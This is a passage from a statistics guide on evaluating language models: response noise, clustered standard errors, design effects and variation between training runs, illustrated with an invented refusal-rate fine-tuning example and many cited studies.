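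A simple check is to compare two runs of the old model on the same prompts, since any differences between them are noise. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) compares how often a model's label changes when the order of the options is reversed with how often it changes when the same prompt is run again. Reversal caused significantly more changes in six of ten models. The other four had already shown an effect of order under deterministic settings, so noise probably hid a real effect.

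### Why lowering the temperature is no remedy

Setting the temperature to zero removes response noise without repeated sampling, but Miller advises against it unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. Suppose a model answers true or false in one token, and its probability of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero it always gives the more likely answer, so every probability above a half becomes 1 and every one below becomes 0. This triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for one response is 1/4 either way, but at temperature zero repeated sampling can no longer reduce it.

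Rounding can also distort heterogeneity. Suppose an intervention raises the chance of refusal from 45% to 55% on one prompt and from 5% to 45% on another. With the same rounding, the model's behaviour appears to change completely on the first prompt and not at all on the second, although the second effect is four times as large.

Temperature can also change the average success rate. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times per configuration on 500 software tasks. One model solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature zero. Success rates still varied between runs at temperature zero, with standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points.

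Latif and colleagues had a similar problem when they evaluated the same saved models twice, with one response per request at temperature zero. A second training method appeared to raise the unsafe rate by 3.0 points the first time and lower it by 5.5 points the second. With eight sampled responses per request, the estimated change was −0.2 points. Some of the instability may have come from the model that graded the responses.

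If the answer is a single token and its probability is available, using that probability as the score removes response noise without changing the model's behaviour. Otherwise, researchers can sample several responses to each prompt and average their scores.

### Choosing the number of repeats

The right K depends on the behaviour being scored. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 versions of the prompt and 100 responses to each. They divided the variation in single responses among its sources.

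| Source of variation | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | 36% | 4% |
| Choice of model | 41% | 51% |
| Combination of model and wording | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated sampling | 11% | 34% |

The share of variation that comes from repeated sampling is three times as large for the number of ideas as for their originality, although both scores come from the same responses. The third row shows that the effect of a wording depends on the model, which is a form of heterogeneity.

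The 36% for wording is specific to these prompts. Some of them changed the task considerably, for instance by telling the model it was the most creative person on the planet, while typos and synonyms made little difference. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across Messing's four wordings of the MMLU questions, which kept the meaning the same.

A small pilot with repeats gives the two variances needed to choose K. If writing and checking a new prompt costs as much as c repeats, where one repeat is a call to each version, the most efficient choice is about

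K = √( c × response noise for one repeat / variance of true effects )

In the invented example, the variance of the response noise in one repeat is about 3.5 times the variance of the true effects. If a new prompt costs as much as ten repeats, K should be about 6. If new prompts are free, K should be 1. If the company also wants to measure heterogeneity in that case, K should be 2 on at least some prompts.

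K can vary between prompts. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) samples each prompt until its estimate is precise or stable enough. In an evaluation of 200 items with ten planned runs each, this removed 57% to 97% of the runs, depending on the setting, and led to the same overall conclusions.

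## Prompts that are not independent

With pairing, the 6-point gap between medicine and coding is significant, but only if the five variants of each template are treated as independent. If the fine-tuning makes the model refuse to give the dose of one drug, the model will probably also refuse for the other four drugs in that template, so a standard error that counts each variant as a new observation is too small.

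### Where related prompts come from

A cluster is a set of prompts whose results are related. Clusters usually come from how somebody built the suite, so the construction records are the best place to look for them. Without records, an analyst can compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

| Source of dependence | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared passages | Several questions about one article | Passage identifiers |
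| Translations | One mathematics problem in ten languages | Item numbers that recur across languages |
| Templates | The same request about five drugs | Template identifiers, or prompts that match once names and numbers are masked |
| Near-duplicates | Two contributors copy the same well-known attack | Long shared strings of words, or embeddings |
| Prompts written by one model | Fifty prompts generated from one seed example | Generation logs, or embeddings |
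| Repeated answers | Ten responses to one prompt, entered as ten rows | Count the distinct prompts and compare with the number of rows |

Prompts with different identifiers can still be related. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), one set of evaluation prompts has 195 identifiers, but some differ only in a suffix that marks a paraphrase. Removing the suffixes leaves 75 distinct questions.

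Clusters can also vary greatly in size within one suite. In *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) built 959 multiple-choice questions from several sources. Of these, 400 concern minimum wages in 44 US jurisdictions, so they form 44 clusters. Another 192 concern people or things that share a name, and each of those questions is its own cluster. There are 489 clusters in all. To check whether their results depended on how they defined the clusters, Wang and colleagues also planned a second analysis with 132 coarser groups, which link questions that share documents.

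Repeated answers to the same question are the easiest case to spot, and treating them as independent is a common mistake. Miller warns that pooling all the answers to all the questions gives the wrong standard error, because several answers to one question are not independent draws. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, connect this mistake to what Hurlbert called pseudoreplication, treating repeated measurements of one experimental unit as if they came from several.

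### The clustered standard error

Let n be the number of prompts, m the number of variants per template and σ² the variance of the paired differences. Let r be the correlation between the paired differences of two variants of the same template. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Each of the n prompts contributes a variance of σ². It also has m − 1 relatives in its own template, each of which contributes a covariance of rσ², while prompts from other templates contribute nothing. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

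Var(mean difference) = [ nσ² + n(m − 1)rσ² ] / n² = (σ²/n) × [ 1 + (m − 1)r ]

The first factor is the usual variance for independent prompts. The second is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) takes from Kish's 1965 work on surveys. The design effect is 1 when r is 0, so clustering does not increase the variance, and m when r is 1, so each template counts as a single prompt however many variants it has. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

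This formula assumes that every template has the same number of variants and the same correlation. The clustered standard error needs neither assumption. In Miller's version for paired differences, the analyst subtracts the mean difference from every paired difference, adds up the resulting deviations within each template, squares each total and sums the squares:

SE = (1/n) × √( sum over templates of (total deviation in the template)² )

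When the new model refuses all five variants of a medicine template and the old model answered them all, each variant's difference is 0.91 above the mean of 0.09. The five variants add (5 × 0.91)², or 20.7, to the sum of squares if they are treated as a cluster, compared with 5 × 0.91², or 4.1, if they are treated as independent. On another template, one variant might go from an answer to a refusal, one the other way, and three stay the same. These deviations nearly cancel, so the template adds 0.2 as a cluster instead of 2.0. If variants moved independently, such increases and decreases in the sum would balance out, and the clustered standard error would be about the same as the usual one.

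When every template has the same number of variants, a shortcut is to average the paired differences within each template and treat the 120 averages as the data.

Suppose the company in the invented example runs the medicine prompts twice through each version and averages the results, so that the standard deviation of the paired differences is about 0.40 in both groups. If all prompts were independent, the standard error of the gap would be 0.40 × √(2/600), or 2.3 points, and the averages for each template would have a standard deviation of 0.40/√5, or 0.18. Suppose the company finds 0.29 instead of 0.18. The design effect is then (0.29/0.18)², or 2.6, so r is (2.6 − 1)/4, or 0.4.

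| | Prompts treated as independent | Clustered by template |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 2.3 points | 3.7 points |
| Gap divided by standard error (z) | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 95% interval | 1.5 to 10.5 points | −1.3 to 13.3 points |
| P value | 0.009 | 0.11 |

The estimate is still 6 points, but it is no longer significant. The 600 prompts in each group carry as much information as about 230 independent ones (600/2.6).

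### How much clustering matters in practice

Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The design effects in the table are the squares of Miller's ratios between the two standard errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error / naive error | Design effect |
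|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 |

RACE-H needs little correction because it has only about three questions per passage and the correlation implied by the ratio is about 0.1, compared with nearly 0.3 for MGSM.

Counting repeated answers as new data can have a similar effect. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), Żatuchin asked four models 120 questions, such as who is the best estate agent in Warsaw, five times each and recorded whether each response named a person. The 20 responses to each question had a correlation of 0.258, so the design effect was 5.9 and the 2,400 responses held about as much information as 407 independent ones. For the nine questions with exact translations, the models named someone in 36.7% of responses to the English versions and 15.6% of responses to the local-language versions.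 If the 180 responses on each side were independent, this 21-point difference would have a P value below 0.00001, but Żatuchin obtained 0.074 after allowing for clustering.

Repeated ratings can carry even less information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of the same item by the same model carried as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings.

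Clustering also weakens safety claims based on finding no harmful responses. Kaur calculates that if a model's harm rate were 1%, 299 approximately independent prompts would be enough to keep the chance of seeing no harm below 5%. AdvBench, a safety benchmark, easily meets this requirement if its 520 prompts are approximately independent. With a design effect of 2.6, they would be equivalent to only 200 independent prompts.

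### Measuring the correlation on paired differences

Miller's ratios and Żatuchin's correlation describe scores, but claims about an intervention depend on paired differences, which can be much more or much less correlated than the scores.

Suppose the old model refuses every variant of some templates and no variant of the others. Its scores are almost perfectly correlated within templates. If the fine-tuning changes a few responses at random, the differences are uncorrelated, because pairing cancels what the variants had in common. Now suppose the old model refuses nothing, and the fine-tuning makes it refuse every variant of 9% of the templates. The old scores show no correlation, but the differences within each template are identical, so five variants give no more information than one.

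If the effect in percentage points is the same on every prompt, the paired differences vary only because of response noise, which is independent from one prompt to the next. Their correlation r is then zero, however similar the prompts are. When the effect varies between templates, r is positive and the usual standard error is likely to be too small.

Clustering can greatly change the standard error even when residuals are almost uncorrelated within clusters. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) simulated a treatment that raised the outcome by 1 in half of 100 clusters and lowered it by 1 in the others. After subtracting the average effect, the residuals had a within-cluster correlation of only 0.001, yet the clustered standard error was 0.100, compared with 0.004 for the usual one.

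*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Gemini models flatter or agree with users, makes the opposite error. It treated 8,830 responses to 350 prompts as independent. The paper reports a correlation of 0.171 within prompts and a design effect of 5.15, and concludes that its intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow. That correction is right for the average score of all the models but too large for comparisons between generations of models, because every generation answered the same prompts. The original test of the difference between generations gave a statistic of 294. A test that compares the generations within each prompt gave 243, whereas dividing the original statistic by the design effect would have given 57.

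Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the correlation on the differences between models, using the ten best models on one leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For the nine pairs of neighbouring models, the median correlation within subjects was 0.001. With about 859 questions per subject, even this correlation gives a design effect of 1.9. The fourth and fifth models differed by 6.6 points, mostly because of particular subjects. Their correlation was 0.036 and the design effect 31.5, which cuts z from about 15 to 2.6. For the fifth and sixth models, accounting for clustering raises the P value from 0.00006 to about 0.12.

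Collecting more responses to the same prompts makes the estimate more precise, but it also raises r because it reduces response noise. The company should therefore estimate r from data with the same number of responses per prompt that it plans to use.

### How many templates the company needs

A study has 80% power if it has an 80% chance of finding a significant result when the effect is real. At the usual 5% level, this requires a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors. To detect a gap of 6 points, the company needs a standard error of 2.1 points, and with 120 templates per group it has 3.7. The number of templates required in each group is

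G = 2 × 2.8² × σ² × [ r + (1 − r)/m ] / gap²

With σ = 0.40, r = 0.4 and m = 5, G is 363. The table shows how G depends on the number of variants.

| Variants per template | Templates per group | Prompts per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 698 | 698 |
| 2 | 489 | 978 |
| 5 | 363 | 1,815 |
| 10 | 321 | 3,210 |
| 20 | about 300 | about 6,000 |

More variants reduce the (1 − r)/m term, but not r. With 120 templates, raising the number of variants from 5 to 20 lowers the standard error only from 3.7 to 3.4 points, and an unlimited number would still leave it at 3.3. Even at that limit, a gap of 6 points would have a z of 1.8, so adding variants could not make it significant. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives the same limit for repeated answers to one problem, which are worth at most 1/r independent observations, or 2.5 when r = 0.4.

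If templates cost nothing to write, one variant of each is best. If a new template costs as much as c extra variants, the most efficient number of variants is about

m = √( c × (1 − r) / r )

This has the same form as the rule for repeated responses in the previous section. For r = 0.4 and c = 10, it gives about 4 variants, so the company's choice of 5 was sensible. But the company needs three times as many templates, and the added ones have to be new requests, because rewording the existing 120 would only make the clusters larger.

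### Choosing what counts as a cluster

The company could cluster by template, by the person who wrote the template, or by topic. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) explain in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that clusters that are too small miss some of the correlation and produce too many false positives, and that the problem gets worse as each cluster grows. Clusters that are too large reduce power, and if there are only a few of them, they can also produce false positives. One common rule is to use the largest feasible clusters. Another is to try several levels and report the largest standard error.

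Abadie and colleagues argue that larger clusters are not always safer, and that the data cannot settle whether to cluster, because that depends on how the researcher sampled the units and assigned the treatment. Their simulated population had 100 clusters, and a random sample of individuals included people from all of them. The usual unclustered 95% intervals contained the true average effect 95% of the time. Clustered intervals were about seven times as wide and contained it every time. If the same 100 clusters had been a random draw from 1,000, the sample could have looked identical, but the clustered intervals would have been right and the unclustered ones too narrow.

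In a paired evaluation, both versions of the model answer every prompt, so the choice of clusters depends only on how the prompts were sampled. The company should cluster by a grouping if its claim extends to groups that are not in the suite. Its claim is about medicine and coding requests in general, most of which fit none of its templates, so it should cluster by template. It should not cluster by topic, because medicine and coding are the two topics it wants to compare, not a sample of topics. If six clinicians each wrote 20 of the medicine templates, and another six would have written noticeably different ones, it should cluster by clinician.

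The same reasoning affects the interpretation of Kotawala's results. If the claim is about the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, they are the whole population of subjects, and the fourth model's lead over the fifth is secure. The lead is much less certain to hold for a different set of subjects.

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models change their stance when a political question uses one side's terms or assumptions, such as "illegal immigrants" instead of "undocumented migrants". The questions covered ten topics in up to three countries. All 40 comparisons were significant in paired tests. Clustering by topic is right for a claim about contentious topics in general, and 38 comparisons were still significant after it, so the main result holds. The other two, both for loaded assumptions in multiple-choice questions, had P values of 0.10 and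 0.16.

### Inferring clusters from the text

Many benchmarks have no template or passage identifiers. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, infer the clusters from embeddings instead. They first checked for clustering with the Hopkins statistic, which is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and close to 1 for strongly clustered ones. The statistic was between 0.61 and 0.90 for all 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks they examined, including GSM8K, HumanEval and GPQA.

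Their method then groups prompts with similar embeddings into clusters. It treats the number of clusters as unknown and gives more weight to cluster counts that fit the model's responses well. By this measure, standard analyses overstate the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

Prompts with similar text may not produce similar behaviour. "How do I kill a python?" and "How do I kill a Python process?" share most of their words, but fine-tuning for caution might change a model's response to only the first. Models can also respond similarly to prompts that are worded differently. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) measures overlap between benchmark questions both by their text and by how models perform on them, and finds that each measure reveals overlaps that the other misses.

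Llewellyn and colleagues' results suggest the strength of the link varies. They ran two small models 25 times on each prompt in four sets of attacks, then predicted the success rate of prompts they had held back. For one model, using the clusters reduced prediction error by 73% on attacks with terminal control codes, but by only 4% on attacks hidden inside other text. The clusters also closely matched human judgements of which prompts were related.

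The factor of 1.3 to 5.6 is probably too high as an estimate of the design effect. It is the number of prompts divided by the number of clusters, which assumes that every prompt in a cluster has the same success rate. For the company's suite, this calculation gives a factor of 5, but the design effect is 2.6. The study also measured success rates rather than the effect of an intervention, so it does not show how correlated paired differences would be.

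The clustered method's intervals can be too narrow for claims about attacks in general. On the control-code attacks, the naive 95% interval for one model's success rate was 22% to 40%, while the clustered method gave 24% to 28%. The clustered interval was narrower, even though the method found fewer independent samples, because the method averages over the clusters in the benchmark and does not account for clusters missing from it.

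Embeddings are more useful for proposing clusters of prompts than for deciding how much those clusters matter. The clustered standard error estimates the correlation within clusters from the paired differences, so it will be close to the usual standard error if the differences for similar prompts are uncorrelated. With many clusters, grouping some unrelated prompts therefore does little harm, and less than missing a real cluster.

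Kotawala's analysis usefully checks the result by repeating the calculation with random clusters. The correlation within these clusters was about zero, and the original verdicts did not change. Four of the nine gaps were too small for the benchmark to detect with 80% power, compared with six when the clusters were subjects. When Kotawala grouped questions by how many of the models had answered them correctly, all nine gaps were too small to detect. But these difficulty groups are a poor choice of cluster, because nobody sampled the questions by difficulty and the groups depend on the same responses that the test uses.

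### Few clusters and small suites

The clustered standard error is an estimate, and it tends to be too small when there are few clusters. Didenko and colleagues cite a conventional minimum of about 50 clusters and report that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests at the 5% level give false positives 8% to 12% of the time. The company's 120 templates per group are well above that minimum, but six clinicians are too few clusters.

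One remedy is the jackknife, which recalculates the estimate G times, leaving out a different cluster each time:

SE² = [ (G − 1)/G ] × sum over clusters of (estimate without the cluster − full estimate)²

According to *Testing the Significance of the Difference-in-Differences Coefficient via Doubly Randomised Inference* (2025), Hansen has shown that this variance estimate is never biased downwards, even when clusters differ in size. MacKinnon and colleagues also recommend reporting the recalculated estimates themselves. Readers should know, for example, if leaving out one clinician's templates reduces the gap from 6 points to 2.

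The wild cluster bootstrap tests directly whether the gap is zero. The analyst subtracts the overall mean effect from every paired difference, then multiplies all the results in each cluster by a randomly chosen +1 or −1. This keeps related prompts together but removes any systematic gap. The P value is the share of many such random draws in which the gap, divided by its clustered standard error, is at least as large as in the real data. In simulations in *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2023), new versions of the jackknife and this bootstrap were much more reliable than existing methods when clusters were few or very unequal. But these methods are still limited by the number of clusters. Five clusters allow only 32 patterns of signs, so the bootstrap P value can never be below 1/16.

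The usual 95% interval is unreliable for small prompt suites, even when the prompts are not clustered. If a model refuses all 20 prompts, the usual standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this interval in large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small evaluations and found that the interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. They recommend either the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all refusal rates as equally likely. For 20 refusals out of 20, both have a lower limit of 84%.

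For clustered questions they use a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate, scattered around an overall rate θ:

cluster rate ~ Beta( dθ, d(1 − θ) )

The beta distribution covers values between 0 and 1, and d controls how tightly the clusters gather around θ. The correlation within clusters is 1/(1 + d), so r = 0.4 corresponds to d = 1.5. The model estimates d along with θ. In the simulations, only this method had accurate coverage at every sample size; coverage with the clustered standard error was too low in small samples.

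That comparison favours the Bayesian intervals, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true values from the same distributions that the Bayesian analysis assumed. They also tried other distributions, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones. A bigger limitation for the company is that Bowyer and colleagues model clustering and pairing separately, while the company's data have both. Mixed-effects models, described in the section on subgroups named in advance, can handle the two together.

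### Prompts that share both a topic and a persona

Some suites combine every question with every persona, such as a nurse or a student. Two prompts can then be related through a shared question or a shared persona, so clustering by only one of these misses some related pairs. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, for example, gave models descriptions of 2,700 invented users, each followed by the same survey questions. Under clustered inference, several apparent effects of the user's race and age were no longer significant, while the effect of stated political ideology remained large.

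Two-way clustering calculates the variance three times:

Var(two-way) = Var(clustered by question) + Var(clustered by persona) − Var(clustered by both)

The last term is the variance computed by clustering prompts that share both features. The first two terms each include this variance, so the formula subtracts it once. If each combination of features occurs only once, the last term is the usual variance for independent prompts.

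Suppose the company builds 600 medicine prompts by combining 30 questions with 20 personas, and the paired differences again have a standard deviation of 0.40. Variation between questions accounts for 30% of the variance in these differences, and variation between personas accounts for 5%.

| Clustering | Design effect | Standard error of the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.6 points |
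| Persona only | 2.5 | 2.6 points |
| Question only | 6.7 | 4.2 points |
| Question and persona | 8.2 | 4.7 points |

Even the small correlation within personas matters, because each persona appears in 30 prompts. The suite has only 20 personas and 30 questions, so the problem of few clusters applies to both. The company should cluster by persona only if its claim extends to personas outside the suite.

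To find out whether the fine-tuning affects nurses and students differently, the company can subtract one persona's paired difference from the other's within each question, because both personas ask the same 30 questions. This cancels whatever a question contributes equally to both personas, and the standard error comes from the spread of the 30 results. The company can't do this when comparing the effects on medicine and coding, because no template belongs to both groups.

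## Counting training runs

With enough templates, the company could measure the gap between medicine and coding almost exactly for its two models. But it has fine-tuned only once, so more prompts cannot show how much the gap would change in another run.

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) separates claims about an artifact, meaning one finished model, from claims about the procedure that produced it. If the company is deciding whether to release the new model, it only needs to know how that model differs from the old one, and the clustered standard error of 3.7 points is the right one to use. If it wants to know whether fine-tuning on these examples affects medicine more than coding, its question is about the procedure, which it has applied only once. The 1,200 prompts are then repeated measurements of a single comparison, and they are weak evidence about the procedure,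 just as 1,200 exam answers from one pupil are weak evidence about a teaching method.

Treating a difference between models as a difference between the approaches that produced them leads to false positives. In *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, Reimers and Gurevych (2018) compared models produced by the same approach. On one dataset for finding names in text, a standard test at the 5% level found a significant difference in up to 26% of cases. The models may really have differed, even though the approach was the same.

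### Adding runs to the model

For one prompt and one training run,

observed effect = method effect + run deviation + prompt-by-method variation + noise

The method effect is the mean effect in the prompt's subgroup over all the runs and prompts that the claim covers. The run deviation is how far one run's effect in that subgroup is from this mean. It can differ between subgroups, so one run might produce a model that is unusually cautious about medicine but typical on coding. Prompt-by-method variation arises because the method affects some prompts more than others in every run. The noise includes randomness in the model's responses and anything peculiar to one run on one prompt.

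Adding prompts averages out everything except the run deviation. Adding runs averages out the run deviation and the noise, but not the prompt-by-method variation if every run answers the same prompts. With J runs, the variance of the gap is therefore about

Var(gap) = (standard error from the prompts)² + τ²/J

where τ is the standard deviation of the gap across runs. A deviation that is the same for medicine and coding cancels. If each group's effect varies by 3 points and the two deviations have a correlation of 0.5, τ is also 3 points.

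Suppose τ is 3 points in the invented example, and each pair of runs consists of a newly fine-tuned model and the original. The standard error is √(3.7² + 3²), or 4.8 points, with one pair and √(3.7² + 3²/3), or 4.1 points, with three.

| Templates per group | 1 pair | 3 pairs | 10 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 4.8 points | 4.1 points | 3.8 points |
| 363 | 3.7 points | 2.8 points | 2.3 points |
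| 1,000 | 3.3 points | 2.2 points | 1.6 points |
| Unlimited | 3.0 points | 1.7 points | 0.9 points |

The figures for several pairs are slightly too high, because extra runs also reduce the noise in the 3.7 points. Even so, the company cannot establish a gap of 6 points by retraining alone. Using 363 templates would give 80% power for a claim about its two models, but that is not enough for a claim about the method. For that, the company would need about 600 templates per group and five pairs of runs.

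### How much runs differ

The best-known measurements concern accuracy. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and compared training recipes. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which set the order of the data and some of the initial weights. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4. Their range of 7.7 points was larger than every recipe effect the researchers had measured.

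The range tends to grow with the number of runs, so it is not a proper threshold, but the conclusion holds without it. If single runs have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 6.2 points. The largest effect from a single comparison of recipes, 6.3 points, is therefore about one standard error. The 4.4 estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

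The second run scored 7.5 points lower than the first, and 6.9 of those points came from logic, one of the three subgroups averaged to give the score. The logic score fell from 56.2 to 35.6. An analyst with only those two runs could easily have reported that a training recipe harms logic and spares mathematics.

Some other behaviours were much more stable. All three models reasoned in Greek almost all the time, and the median length of their reasoning ranged only from 132 to 152 words. The length result is better evidence of stability, because the Greek result is partly a ceiling effect. But the share of answers that ignored the requested format varied widely, at 10%, 41% and 3%.

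*PRIOR* (2026) also found that the variation between training runs depends on the prompts. Across three runs of one training method for a model that reads images, the standard deviation was 0.75 points on one benchmark and 3.36 on another. Overall, the standard deviation was 1.08 points for this method and 0.19 for the alternative, so an analyst should not assume that two methods vary equally between runs.

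In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) report much more data on refusals. They took small models from 75 pretraining runs and gave each the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order. The share of harmful requests that a model failed to refuse had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across pretraining runs on the same data and 2.1 points across repeats of the safety training. Response noise contributed only 0.15 points, so sampling more responses would not have helped.

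Their results also allow a rough check on the invented τ. They list separate rates for benign and plainly harmful prompts for 12 models built from three pretraining runs. The gap between the two rates varied by about 1.5 points across repeats of the safety training and by about 3 points across pretraining runs. Subtracting a fixed original model's rates would not change the first figure. A τ of 3 points is therefore plausible but perhaps high for a company that repeats only the fine-tuning, although these models have only a billion parameters.

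An effect can be much larger than the variation between runs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two models on two harmless datasets, five times each. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of 440 unsafe requests, depending on the seed. But fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case. One run would have been enough to find the direction of the effect, but not to compare the two datasets.

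The effect of a prompt can also depend on the training run. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured 32 cognitive biases, mostly as the difference between a model's responses to a neutral prompt and to one designed to trigger the bias. Some biases were near zero with one fine-tuning seed and much larger with another. Bias scores averaged over three seeds correlated at 0.49 and 0.59 with those of the original fine-tuned models. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that averaging largely preserves the pattern, but correlations of that size show only moderate agreement.

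### Single prompts and outlier runs

Training runs with similar average scores can still respond differently to individual prompts. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, but two runs gave different answers to about 5% of the questions. The paper's main example, from a task called MRPC, cannot be right, because two models that are each 90% accurate must both be correct on at least 80% of the items, and the paper reports 52%.

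If the company lists the prompts on which refusals rose most, some of those increases will therefore be specific to its one training run. Sampling more responses from the same model won't remove them, because that model really does refuse those prompts more often.

Occasionally a whole run goes wrong. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes and counted a run as an outlier if its accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean for its size. Two of the 50 runs were outliers. Both were at the largest size and had sudden spikes in their training loss.

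This rule can never identify an outlier among three runs, because no value among three can be more than 1.15 standard deviations from their mean. The low Greek run is almost exactly that far away. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest it may reflect an occasional failure rather than ordinary variation, but they would need many more runs to find out.

### Inference with few runs

The simplest valid analysis is to calculate the gap once per run and treat those gaps as the data. Suppose three pairs give gaps of 3, 6 and 9 points. The mean is 6, the standard deviation is 3 and the standard error is 3/√3, or 1.7. The usual interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean, from 2.6 to 9.4 points.

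That interval is too narrow because it treats the standard deviation as known. Three runs may happen to lie close together, which makes the standard error far too small. The t distribution allows for this by replacing 1.96 with 4.30 for three runs, so the interval runs from −1.5 to 13.5 points.

| Pairs of runs | Coverage with 1.96 standard errors | Multiplier for 95% coverage | Smallest permutation P value |
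|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 4.30 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 88% | 2.78 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 89% | 2.57 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 92% | 2.26 | 0.002 |

The t interval assumes that run deviations are roughly normal, which occasional failed runs would violate. A permutation test assumes only that the deviations are symmetric. It reverses the signs of the gaps in every possible way and counts how often the mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean. Three gaps have eight possible sign patterns, so the two-sided P value cannot be below 2/8. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) notes that in a similar test, the P value cannot be as low as 0.05 even when all five paired seeds agree.

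When the runs are not paired, the test reshuffles the method labels instead. Kirouane and Petrocheilos applied this test to 15 models from earlier experiments. Six models trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6, and nine with a second phase of other examples averaged 66.7 (P = 0.0008). But the training data also differed between versions of the project. Reshuffling only within versions leaves 16 arrangements and gives a P value of 0.125, so the evidence is only suggestive.

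Bootstrapping works poorly with so few runs. With three runs, one resample in nine contains the same run three times, and the bootstrap standard error is on average about 18% too small. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) warns that the method assumes a sample large enough to represent the whole distribution.

Run-level intervals apply only to the prompts in the suite. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, point out that when all runs share a test set, the spread between runs does not measure how much the difference between methods depends on that set. The unusual templates move all three gaps together. To make a claim about new prompts as well as new runs, the company can use two-way clustering by template and run, as it did for questions and personas, with a multiplier that allows for the small number of runs.

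With 25 runs, bootstrapping works better, and an analyst can resample both the runs and the test items. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, an early language model. The difference between the two had a P value of 0.005 when they resampled only the runs, 0.053 when they resampled only the test items, and 0.132 when they resampled both.

A Bayesian hierarchical model lets the analyst add outside information about τ as a prior, for instance that τ is probably below 6 points. The model combines this prior with the observed spread through partial pooling, which the next section also applies to subgroups. With three runs, the prior strongly influences the result, so the company should publish it and show how the interval changes when the prior allows twice as much variation.

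Few runs are an even weaker basis for claiming that two methods perform equally well. Knopov and Shvai re-examined a comparison that ran each method twice. The methods' scores for separating two classes of image differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if the methods were identical, two runs each gave only about a 3% chance of showing that they were within 0.01 of each other. An 80% chance would have required 12 runs per method.

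### Which runs to repeat

Repeating the fine-tuning on one starting model supports claims only about fine-tuning that model, so a claim about other models needs several starting models. In Chang and colleagues' data, the estimated mean refusal behaviour for a pretraining dataset had a standard error of 2.9 points with one starting model and four repeats of safety training. With two starting models and one repeat each, the standard error was 2.4 points. The second design used half as much safety training, but this comparison leaves out pretraining, which takes much more compute.

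Comparing each fine-tuned model with its own starting model removes much of the variation between models. The bias scores of Sellam and colleagues' 25 BERT models ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Further training on text with swapped pronouns lowered the score by 0.16 on average, and the paired analysis detected this drop (P = 0.001).

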